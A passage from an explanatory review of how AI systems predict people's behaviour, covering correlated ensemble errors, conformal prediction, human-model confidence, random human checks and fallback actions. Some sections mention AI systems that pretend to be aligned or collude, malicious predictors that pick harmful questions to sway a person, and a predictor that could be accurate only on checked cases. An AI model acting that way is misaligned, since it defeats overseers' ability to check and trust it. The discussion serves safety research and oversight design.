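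The study also included a task closer to predicting people's judgements. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies, measured against the human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a researcher rated one résumé unusually harshly, every model would appear to overrate it.

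Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have suited none of the jobs, but those the models misjudged would have gained little from applying elsewhere.

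These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer studies have similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right for only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%). The paper attributes this to correlated errors, though giving weaker models an equal vote probably contributed too.

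*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found similar results for rough numerical estimates. When any two of N estimates have errors with correlation ρ, their average is about as good as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Estimates from different small models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 of them were worth about 1.65 independent estimates. Thirty estimates from a typical single model were worth between 1.1 and 1.3. Mixing models helped, but far less than the number of votes would suggest.

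Voting is more useful when much of the error is random. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels that language models and people gave to the same texts. Taking a majority across models increased their agreement with individual human coders by 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Taking a majority across the human coders helped only slightly more, increasing agreement by 0.08.

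Developers can also require more than a majority of the models to agree. Suppose three models predict whether the scheduling assistant's user would approve of an invitation, and each independently misjudges 5% of good invitations and 5% of bad ones. With a majority vote, the assistant would send 0.7% of the bad invitations. Requiring all three models to predict approval would reduce that to about 0.01%, but the assistant would then ask the user unnecessarily about 14% of the good ones.

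Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this idea on 174,384 votes by 28 language models in four yes-or-no screening tasks. Setting the voting threshold according to the loss from each kind of error, while treating errors as independent, reduced the loss by about 13% compared with a majority vote; the overall reduction was 15.7%. They also show that shared errors keep the error rate of a majority vote from falling below a minimum, as in the formula above.

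### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how well voting can work under good conditions. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving the 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly.

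The model handled each move as a separate task. It received the strategy, the current position and the last move, and returned the next move and the position that resulted. Since it never saw the rest of its history, it couldn't be led astray by a long record of its own errors. The system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

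1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

With p at 0.999 and k at 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of completing the puzzle is 99.9%. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand mistakes. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step.

The errors weren't fully independent even here. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (pieces of words) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The system discarded overlong answers. It also discarded badly formatted ones, which an earlier version had tried to repair. These changes barely affected the average error rate but considerably reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

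Most of the conditions that made this possible are absent when models predict people. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and could calculate the one correct answer for every move in advance, so they could measure p on a sample of moves before choosing k. The scheduling assistant's developers can't calculate whether a colleague would accept an invitation, and they won't find out if the assistant never sends it.

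The formula also requires p to be above one half, so voting doesn't help when the model usually mispredicts a colleague. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using a variety of models. Rewording should help when a particular phrase confuses the model, but not when the model is wrong about how people behave.

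### Shared failures among alignment techniques

Developers also hope that when one safety method fails, others will still work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together, which is no better than using one method.

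They examined seven alignment techniques under seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as AI systems that pretend to be aligned, or tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce. RLHF was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. A version of RLHF that replaces human ratings with an AI system's was vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems. So was weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a capable model on a weaker supervisor's labels. All three techniques rely on judgements of a model's output, so a case that misleads the judge could cause all three to fail.

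The techniques in some other combinations had less in common. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a system that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity, so it doesn't depend on whether people can judge the output. Dung and Mai suggest combining the two, though their table lists both, and all but one of the other techniques, as vulnerable to dangerous generalisation from training.

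The analysis is presented as exploratory and rests on argument rather than experiments. Its table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but according to the text, systems trained with it may be prone to both. Counting shared weaknesses also doesn't give the probability that two methods will fail together, which depends on how often the conditions for failure occur. But shared weaknesses are a reason to doubt that a second method trained on the same kind of human judgement will catch much that the first one misses.

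### When people differ

A majority vote can cause harm even if a model represents people perfectly. Suppose that 2% of pedestrians in a certain situation step into the road, and a model's samples reproduce this exactly. The pedestrian will practically always wait in most of a hundred samples. In the earlier example, a 2% risk was enough to make slowing down the right choice, but a car that acted on the vote would keep its speed. The car should instead use the share of samples in which the pedestrian steps out, about two in a hundred, as a probability.

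Ordinary accuracy figures don't show this loss. If 60% of people would accept an evening meeting and 40% wouldn't, a vote among many samples always predicts acceptance and is right 60% of the time. A single sample predicts refusal 40% of the time, so it is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Voting scores higher, but it is always wrong about the people who would refuse, just as a single reward fitted to annotators who disagree is always wrong about the same people.

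*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) recommends treating this loss of minority answers as an expected result of choosing by consensus. It also reports that training a model to follow instructions sharply reduces the variety of its answers, so voting further narrows a range that was already too narrow. Adding other models may not restore the variety. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cautions that simulating a population with several models is not equivalent to simulating several populations.

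Minority views can disappear before training too, when developers combine several annotators' labels into one. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that standard measures of agreement make this worse, because developers can raise agreement scores by removing annotators who dissent. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts where annotators disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive. Its results suggest that models trained on majority labels are overconfident on these posts. The paper only hypothesises that reward models may have the same problem, because it tested one type of model on one dataset.

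Some disagreement is just error. In a two-to-one split, the dissenting annotator may have misread the post, in which case a vote is the right remedy. Developers can't tell from the votes alone which kind of disagreement they have, but checking whether the dissenters have something in common helps.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) does this by learning rules that predict which content each demographic group considers unsafe, then comparing them with rules learned from majority labels. The majority's rules were closest to those of the groups that made up most of the annotators, such as women, white people and those with a degree. The study proposes adding the other groups' distinctive rules to the majority's. The added rules can only mark more content as unsafe, so they would help a group that objects to something the majority accepts, but not one that finds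 the majority too strict.

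## Detecting when a prediction cannot be trusted

A vote among predictors always produces an answer, even when none of them has a good basis for one. To degrade gracefully, a system also needs a warning that a particular prediction may be wrong, ideally before it acts on that prediction. A model's stated confidence isn't enough, because learned models often assign high confidence to wrong predictions. Four methods use evidence beyond stated confidence.

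| Method | What it needs | When it warns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the human model | The person's recent actions | The person does something the model gave a low probability | A change of mind that the person hasn't acted on yet |
| Disagreement among predictors | Several plausible predictors of the same person | Their predictions differ | Errors that they share |
| Conformal prediction | Past predictions with the true outcomes | More than one outcome remains likely | Situations unlike the past ones |
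| Random checks | A person who answers a small share of cases | The person's answer differs from the prediction | Rare errors, until after a great many decisions |

The response to a warning is a separate choice, but most of the work below assumes that the system either asks the person or keeps a greater distance.

### Confidence in the human model

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, studied a small drone flying through a room where someone is walking. The drone's model assumes that the person is heading straight for a known destination. It gives each possible step a probability proportional to

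e^(βQ),

where Q is the value of the step to the person, in this case how directly it leads to the destination. This is the noisy-rationality model again, except that β now multiplies Q instead of dividing it. A higher β therefore means more predictable behaviour.

Fisac and colleagues estimate β during the drone's flight and treat it as a measure of how well the model explains what the person is doing, whereas researchers usually treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. For example, someone who steps around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but if the spill isn't on the drone's map, the steps are unlikely under the model and the estimate of β falls.

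The estimate changes by Bayes' rule. After each action, the system multiplies its belief in each value of β by the probability that this value gave to the action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that there are two actions, with values of 1 and 0, and that β is either 5 or 0.5. The person chooses the better action 99.3% of the time if β is 5, and 62.2% of the time if it is 0.5. A system that is 90% sure that β is 5 predicts the better action with a probability of

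0.9 × 0.993 + 0.1 × 0.622 = 0.956.

Now the person chooses the worse action. This had a probability of only 0.67% if β is 5, but 37.8% if β is 0.5. The belief that β is 5 becomes

(0.9 × 0.0067) / (0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.1 × 0.378) = 0.14,

and the probability that the system gives to the better action next time falls from about 96% to 67%. Confidence returns more slowly than it goes. The person would have to choose the better action nine times in a row to bring the belief back to 90%.

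A long period of expected behaviour can make the test much less sensitive. If the person had chosen the better action 20 times before the surprise, the belief that β is 5 would have stayed above 99.9% afterwards. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the belief slightly towards an even spread at every step, so that older observations count for less.

When β is low, the person's predicted positions spread out across the room. The drone's planner rejects any position with more than a 1% chance of a collision, so the drone leaves more space around the person.

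To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone that estimated β as it flew among them. They compared it with drones that kept β fixed at 10 or 0.05. All three did about equally well when people walked straight to a known destination. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drones didn't know about, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer and arrived later. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the drone that estimated β was several seconds faster.

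The method can respond only to what a person has already done. A pedestrian who waits at the kerb, as predicted, and then steps out gives no warning before the step. A low β also doesn't indicate what the person will do instead. If someone walks steadily towards a door that is not among the model's listed goals, the low-β forecast spreads in every direction, even though the person isn't moving randomly.

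The drone also somewhat underestimates the danger of a path, as Fisac and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts only the risk at the path's most dangerous moment. If a path had ten moments with independent risks of 0.9% each, the total risk would be 8.6%, but the planner would count 0.9% and accept the path. The error is usually smaller in practice, because risks at neighbouring moments overlap a lot and the drone keeps replanning.

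Early versions of the method were also slow, because they calculated a probability for every position the person might reach. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots in earlier demonstrations therefore had to move slowly, among two people at most. Lu and colleagues simulate many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor, which is about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. Their system makes 125 predictions a second, so someone walking at one metre per second moves less than a centimetre between predictions.

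The system also estimates β and the person's destination together, which helps it tell an erratic walker from one who is heading somewhere else on its list of possible destinations. A real robot using the system moved safely among several people with different destinations. However, the developers have to supply the list. Each simulated person also keeps the same destination and β throughout a forecast, so the forecast doesn't allow for someone who changes their mind partway.

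### Disagreement among predictors

Disagreement between several predictors of the same person can provide a warning before the person does anything surprising. Suppose developers have several programs that predict how someone would answer a question. They know that one is good, but not which one, and the others may be arbitrarily bad or even malicious. Christiano proposed searching for questions on which the predictors disagree and asking the person those questions, since the answers would expose the bad predictors.

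The search creates a danger of its own. A malicious predictor could disagree on purpose about a strange question that does harm when the person reads it. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Jessica Taylor, who also proposed quantilizers, suggests using only questions that come up naturally:

1. The system takes the questions in the order they arrive and deals with each before it sees the next.
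2. If the predictors that have scored well so far disagree substantially, the system asks the person, uses that answer, and updates every predictor's score.
3. If they agree, the system uses their shared answer.

A bad predictor can still wait for a particular question to come up, but it can't make one up.

In the simplest case, this takes very few questions. Suppose the person always gives the same answer to the same question, the good predictor is always right, and the system drops any other predictor after one mistake. Each question then eliminates at least one predictor. With ten predictors, the system asks at most nine questions and never gives a wrong answer. Real people's answers vary, so even a good predictor will sometimes be wrong, and the system can't drop predictors so quickly. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions would stay small in more general cases.

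Predictors may also disagree when the system can't stop to ask the person, for example when a car is approaching a junction. Taylor's partial solution is to predict which questions will come up later and ask about disputed ones in advance. The search for these questions has to be weak, considering few possibilities and ignoring how the predictors work inside. Otherwise a malicious predictor regains its influence over what the person reads.

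*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a method for imitating people whose actions vary. The imitator gives each model of the person a weight, which rises when the model predicts the person's actions well. At each step, it uses only the models with the highest weights, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

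Suppose that the scheduling assistant has two such models of how its user would respond to a meeting request.

| Response | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Decline | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Accept and cancel a colleague's appointment | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask the user | – | – | 15% |

An imitator that averaged the two models would cancel the appointment 2.5% of the time. As long as model A keeps a high weight, this one never cancels it without asking, so it avoids the KL penalty's weakness in the earlier example of the deleted files.

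Much of the earlier theory, including that behind DAgger, assumes that an imitator can attempt the same task repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. They give the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email and can't restart a relationship after a mistake. Their imitator learns during a single continuous run, and training never formally ends.

The correct model is provably likely to remain among the top models throughout. If it does, the imitator's behaviour approaches the person's and its probability of asking for help falls towards zero. Events that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge also remain unlikely with the imitator, and nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance. But the upper limit on an event's probability with the imitator in charge can fall slowly as the event becomes less likely with the person in charge,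 because it depends on the logarithm of that second probability.

The guarantee on the number of questions is weak. If the probability of asking at each step is cubed and the results are added up over the imitator's lifetime, the expected total is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Here |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the correct model's starting weight. α sets how small a model's weight can become before the imitator ignores it. The chance that the imitator ever ignores the correct model is at most α/w, so α has to be much smaller than w. But halving α makes the limit on the number of questions eight times as large.

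In practice, the imitator can need far fewer questions than the theoretical limit. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent and asked her an average of 487 questions over 32,768 steps. No client left in any of the 20 runs, though in most steps nobody needed a recommendation. If all the models start with equal weights, the theoretical limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ questions, far more than the 32,768 the imitator would ask if it asked at every step. The theorem shows that questions eventually become rarer, but it doesn't help a developer estimate how many a real system would need.

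Cohen and colleagues also describe others' experiments with simpler signals. In work by Hoque and colleagues in 2021, for example, the imitator starts asking questions when its estimated error rises above a threshold and stops when the estimate falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but interrupts less often, which may suit a busy person better.

The proofs assume that the imitator's initial set of models includes the correct model of the person. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model will differ somewhat from a real person. If all the top models make the same mistake, their predictions match and the imitator acts without asking. This is a serious problem for predictors built on language models, because their errors are correlated.

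### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that follow written instructions. The system, KnowNo, uses a language model to list four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives a confidence for each option, and KnowNo keeps those above a threshold. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

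The threshold comes from past cases with known answers. The scheduling assistant's developers could collect 99 earlier proposals along with the colleagues' real replies. For each one, they subtract the confidence that the model gave to the real reply from 1, so that a more surprising reply gets a higher score. They sort the scores and, for 95% coverage, take the 95th smallest. In general, with N cases and a permitted error rate of ε, they take the score in position

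(N + 1) × (1 − ε),

rounded up. Suppose that this score is 0.8. From then on, the set contains every reply with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives 55% to acceptance, 30% to a request for another time and 15% to refusal, the set contains the first two, and the assistant shouldn't assume that the colleague will accept.

This works because a new case from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model produces larger sets, so the system asks more often, but the coverage stays the same.

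Ren and colleagues saw this when they compared two language models on kitchen tasks, with a target of 85% correct plans. Both reached 87%, but Google's PaLM 2 needed help in 67% of tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options listed last, needed it in 86%. With PaLM 2, a simpler method that adds options until their combined confidence is high enough needed help in 81% of tasks to do equally well.

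Without help, the robot chose a correct plan 62% of the time. Even with help, it completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution. The guarantee also depends on the person always answering correctly.

Like average accuracy, coverage can hide large differences between people. Prediction sets with 95% coverage overall could contain the right reply 99% of the time for nine colleagues in ten and only 59% of the time for the tenth.

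### When three predictions must all be right

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to keep a car away from pedestrians. The score here is the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual positions, so the threshold is the radius of a circle around the predicted position. The car plans a route that stays outside the circles.

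The route is safe only if the pedestrian is inside the circle at every moment. As in the scheduling assistant's chain, three 5% chances of failure can add up to 15%. With three 95% circles, or three 95% sets of possible answers, the guarantee that all three hold is therefore only 85%.

To guarantee 95% coverage overall, each of the three sets needs 98.3% coverage. This makes the sets larger and raises the minimum number of past cases from 19 to 59. For 20 predictions, each set needs 99.75% coverage and at least 399 past cases. With fewer cases than the minimum, the required rank is higher than the number of cases, so the set has to include every possible outcome.

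KnowNo avoids this loss by treating a whole sequence of steps as one case. It scores each sequence by its worst step, where the model's confidence in the right option was lowest. A single threshold then covers the sequence. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it had to ask for help at least once in 92% of them.

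The scheduling assistant's developers could calibrate whole requests in the same way. They would need past requests with known right answers at all three stages, which would be much harder to collect than separate examples for each stage. Someone would also have to pick the right option from each set before the next stage began. KnowNo relies on the person to do this, and every step in its past sequences follows correct earlier steps.

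### People who react to the robot

The ranking argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. Replies collected in a quiet month may not be exchangeable with those from a busy one. The problem is deeper when the system's own actions change how people behave.

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car doesn't affect the pedestrians, and argue that this is roughly true if the car drives cautiously. But data from people crossing in front of a slow car may not apply when the car speeds up. Changing the radius changes how the car drives, which changes how people walk, so the radius may no longer be right.

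*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Its system starts with a radius large enough to be safe, such as two metres. The car drives with one plan while the system measures how far pedestrians stray from the predictions. Before changing the plan, the system adds a margin to the measured radius for how much pedestrians could react. This margin is the size of the change multiplied by the furthest that a one-unit change could move a pedestrian. For example, if the measured radius is 0.8 metres, the plan changes by 0.4 units and each unit could move a pedestrian by up to 0.5 metres, the new radius is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0 metre.

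This keeps the guarantee valid in every round, but it requires a great deal of data. To allow for an unlucky sample, the method reduces the permitted failure rate by

√(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of encounters observed under the current plan and δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. If the permitted failure rate is 5% and δ is 1%, the reduction uses up the whole 5% unless N is more than 921. The car would need that many encounters with each new plan.

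Developers must also know how strongly people can react to the car. The method assumes that a small change in driving causes at most a proportionally small change in walking. This is doubtful at a crossing, where a pedestrian who would have waited may cross if the car is slightly slower, and so end up several metres from where they would have been. A margin wide enough to allow for this might leave the car hardly able to move.

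Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, adapt the theory of performative prediction by Perdomo's team. Their system measures the errors, sets a new safety distance, observes how the others react, and repeats this until the distance stops changing. They prove that the process settles if the sensitivity of the safety distance to behaviour, multiplied by the sensitivity of behaviour to the safety distance, is below 1.

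The guarantee is meant for the final behaviour. In earlier rounds, each distance is based on behaviour under the previous controller, so it may be too small for the new one. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. But the other agents were planning programs, and people may react less consistently.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) alternates between planning the robot's path and estimating how uncertain people's movements would be given that path. It reports a good balance between efficiency and consideration for others in simulated crowds of different densities, and leaves experiments in real crowds to future work.

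### Random checks against the real person

All of these tests can miss a confident error on which all the predictors agree. Checking predictions at random can still find it, because they are chosen regardless of how doubtful they look.

Christiano describes such a system in *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs a person's judgment, it tosses a heavily biased coin, which might land heads 0.001% of the time. If the coin lands heads, the system consults the person. In every case, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin landed heads. The predictor must have no way of telling how the coin will land. Otherwise, it could be accurate only in the cases that someone checks.

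One person could oversee many machines this way, and could spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds. Christiano suggests using these long reviews to compare the predictor with a person's quick judgment. Developers would record some decisions, let the person think about them at length, and see whether the predictor or the quick judgment came closer to the person's final conclusion. If the predictor did, there would be less reason to prefer a hurried human decision.

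Christiano gives two reasons not to reduce the checks to zero. Someone who is consulted once a century may forget how to do the job, and the predictor needs examples to learn from. A stronger predictor needs fewer examples because it can infer more from other evidence. For example, it can predict that someone who says "please be careful with those boxes" would object to a plan that drops the boxes, even if it has never watched people drop boxes.

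He also argues that a system with a weak predictor may make mistakes that a person would catch, but that those mistakes won't come from having different preferences from the person. This seems too optimistic when errors are systematic. If the predictor always overestimates how much risk the user would accept, the system will act as if it preferred more risk than she does.

Random checks find rare errors very slowly. If the system checks 1% of its decisions and makes one error in every 1,000, the chance that any given decision is both wrong and checked is

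0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001.

On average, the first checked error comes after 100,000 decisions. By then the system has made about 100 errors and acted on about 99 of them unnoticed. There is a 37% chance that 100,000 decisions will pass without a checked error. With Christiano's example of a 0.001% checking rate, the average wait is 100 million decisions.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how many decisions the system makes. A scheduling assistant that handles ten requests a day per user would take 27 years to reach 100,000 requests with one user, and one day with 10,000 users. But pooled checks measure the average error rate across users, so they could easily miss that the assistant is nearly always wrong about one of them.

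Checks may also find an error too late. Christiano allows the person to give feedback long after the decision, which is acceptable if the error was a badly timed meeting but not if a car has already hit someone. When the harm cannot be undone, random checks can show how often the system fails, but they do not prevent the failure.

Random checks are still a good way to measure reliability, because they don't depend on the model being right about its own errors. By the same calculation as for the quantilizer's samples, if 3,000 random checks find no errors, the error rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, as long as the system's situation doesn't change and the person's answers are reliable.

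Developers can find errors faster by checking a larger share of the decisions where errors are more likely, such as those on which predictors disagree. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and its predictors disagree on 1,000 decisions, which include 50 of the errors. Checking 1,000 decisions at random would find one error on average. Checking 500 disputed decisions and 500 others, each set chosen at random, would find about 25.

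The developers could still estimate the overall error rate by counting each error found among the disputed decisions twice and each error found among the other 99,000 decisions 198 times. Checks of those 99,000 decisions would find an error in only about one round out of four. If the developers stopped checking them because they found so few errors there, they would have no way to measure the 50 errors on which the predictors agree.

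## Fallback actions and how they fail

Conformal sets, disagreement among predictors and similar methods can flag a doubtful prediction, but the system still has to act. A fallback is a safer action or a simpler method that the system uses when its main prediction is flagged. Every fallback has drawbacks, and each can fail in its own way.

### When to act and when to ask

Suppose the scheduling assistant gains G when it acts correctly and loses L when it acts wrongly, and that asking the user first costs c. If its prediction is right with probability p, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. Asking is worth G − c, provided that the user gives the right answer. Acting is therefore better only if

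p > 1 − c / (G + L).

Suppose a correct invitation is worth 10, a wrong one −90, and an interruption −1. The threshold for acting without asking is then 1 − 1/100, or 99%. Compared with asking, acting leaves the user 1 better off when the assistant is right and 99 worse off when it is wrong, so the assistant needs 99 correct actions to make up for one mistake.

The 99% applies to the whole chain. If the three models make independent errors and any error makes the result wrong, each model must be right about 99.7% of the time, because 0.997 cubed is about 0.99. If each is right only 95% of the time, the assistant should ask every time unless it can identify requests on which it does much better.

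| Chance that the whole prediction is right | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.7% (three stages at 95%) | −4.3 | 9 | 0 |
| 95% | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 99% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 99.7% | 9.7 | 9 | 0 |

If the user can't be reached, the choice is between acting and doing nothing, and the threshold falls to L / (G + L), or 90%. Three stages at 95% don't meet that threshold either.

The confidence the assistant needs before acting depends on the action. If the penalty for a mistake were only 10, the assistant could act at 95% confidence. If the penalty were 990, as it might be for wrongly cancelling a hospital appointment, the assistant would need 99.9%. A single threshold for every action will therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

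Overconfidence makes the rule fail without warning. If the assistant reports 99.5% confidence on requests where it is right 95% of the time, it will act on them and earn an average of 5 per request instead of the 9 it would earn by asking. The consent predictor was right 94.4% of the time when it was most confident, so with these gains and losses it would have to ask even then.

People also make mistakes. If the user answers correctly with probability h, the threshold becomes h − c / (G + L). When h is 98%, the assistant can act at 97% confidence. But suppose a very cautious assistant asks so often that the user starts approving requests without reading them, and h drops to 90%. Asking is then worth −1, which is worse than doing nothing.

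### From the mildest fallback to the most drastic

Asking is one of five common fallbacks. The table lists them by how much of the task the system gives up.

| Fallback | Example | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow for more possible behaviours | A drone keeps further away from someone who walks unpredictably | Slower or longer routes | No acceptable action is left |
| Use a simpler model | A payment company assesses fraud without some of the usual data | Less accurate predictions | The simpler model makes the same mistake |
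| Ask | The assistant checks a meeting time with its user | The person's time, and a delay | Nobody answers in time |
| Hand over | A safety driver takes the wheel | A person's full attention | The person isn't ready |
| Stop | A robot stands still | The task itself | Standing still is dangerous or blocks others |

Trying the fallbacks in this order is a reasonable default when there is time, because the milder ones preserve more of the system's usefulness. But a system can depart from this order when the situation requires it. For example, a car with one second to act has no time to ask a question, and a car on a railway crossing shouldn't stop there.

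Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025) describe a working example of falling back to simpler models in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*. Their company, Trustly, processes payments directly from bank accounts and uses a model to estimate whether a payment is fraudulent. The model needs data from the customer's bank, but that data may be unavailable. Trustly therefore trains additional models in advance, each without one group of the usual data. When a group is missing, the system sends the payment to the model trained without it.

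If the main model is slow to respond, the system can try it again, but each attempt uses up part of the time limit. With 300 milliseconds in total and 100 for each attempt, three failed attempts leave no time for anything else. Running a fallback model in parallel avoids this but takes extra computation, which may be worthwhile only for large payments. If every model service is down, a very small model inside the main application makes the estimate.

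With this design, developers can measure how much worse each fallback is before they need it. Polleti and colleagues report that the weakest of the ordinary fallback models scored about 9% below the main model on a standard measure of fraud detection, and the small built-in model about 58% below. Fewer than one payment in ten million reached the built-in model. These are the company's own figures, and it has not published a comparison with other designs.

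Covering every combination of missing data becomes impractical as the number of data groups grows. Three groups need six fallback models, one for each way of losing some groups but not all. In general, N groups need 2^N − 2, so ten groups would need 1,022. Trustly keeps only the few that perform well.

The method works because missing data is easy to detect, like the failed parts in Shelton and Koopman's lift. Wrong predictions of what people will do are much harder to detect, and a simpler model may make the same mistakes. If the scheduling assistant's main model overestimates how many evening meetings colleagues will accept, a smaller model trained on the same records probably does too.

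### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

When a system needs an average, such as the share of colleagues who would accept evening meetings, it can combine many simulated answers with a few real ones instead of choosing between a model and a person. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for this that requires no assumptions about how the predictions were produced.

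Suppose 100 people rate a new calendar feature at 4.0 on average. Their digital twins give it 4.5, so the twins are too positive by about 0.5. The twins of 10,000 other people from the same population give it 4.6. Subtracting the 0.5 gives an estimate of 4.1 for the whole population. The twins' bias cancels on average, however large it is, because it affects both groups equally.

The correction introduces noise, though, and with poor twins the result can be less precise than the 100 real answers alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this by giving the simulated answers a weight, λ:

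estimate = real average + λ × (twins of everyone else − twins of the same people).

Here each term in the brackets is an average. With λ at 1, this is the original method. With λ at 0, it ignores the twins and uses only the real answers. For an average, the best weight is

λ = Cov(real, simulated) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(simulated)),

where n is the number of real people and N is the number of additional twins. A useless simulator has no covariance with the real answers, so its weight is zero. The weight can be estimated from the n people for whom both answers exist.

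This is close to the definition of graceful degradation. As the simulator gets worse, it gets less weight in the estimate, and the worst outcome is roughly what the developers would have had without a simulator. With few real answers, the estimated weight will be somewhat off, but in the *PPI++* experiments the weighted method was essentially never worse than using real answers alone.

The same formula limits how much a simulator can help. At the best weight, the variance of the estimate is that of the real average multiplied by

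1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. The correlation for the digital twins of Peng and colleagues was about 0.2, which gives a reduction of at most 4%, even with an unlimited number of twins.

| Correlation | Largest cut in variance | What 1,000 real answers are then worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1,961 |
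| 0.9 | 81% | 5,263 |

In the calendar example, if the twins' answers vary as much as people's answers and have a correlation of 0.2 with them, the best weight for the twins is also about 0.2 and the estimate is 4.02. Giving the twins full weight would make the estimate's variance about 60% larger than ignoring them would.

In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) measured the gains from adding AI predictions to 83 questions from two large US surveys, one about opinions and one about health. They used census data on more than three million people as the larger group. The best language-model predictions were equivalent to adding 2.8% more respondents for the opinion questions and 2.6% more for the health questions. Ordinary machine-learning models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys did better, at 7.5% and 12.2%.

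Language models were more competitive when there was little training data. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.443 with the real answers, about the same as those of a model trained on 1,000 answers. A developer with a new question and no earlier data might therefore start with a language model and replace it later.

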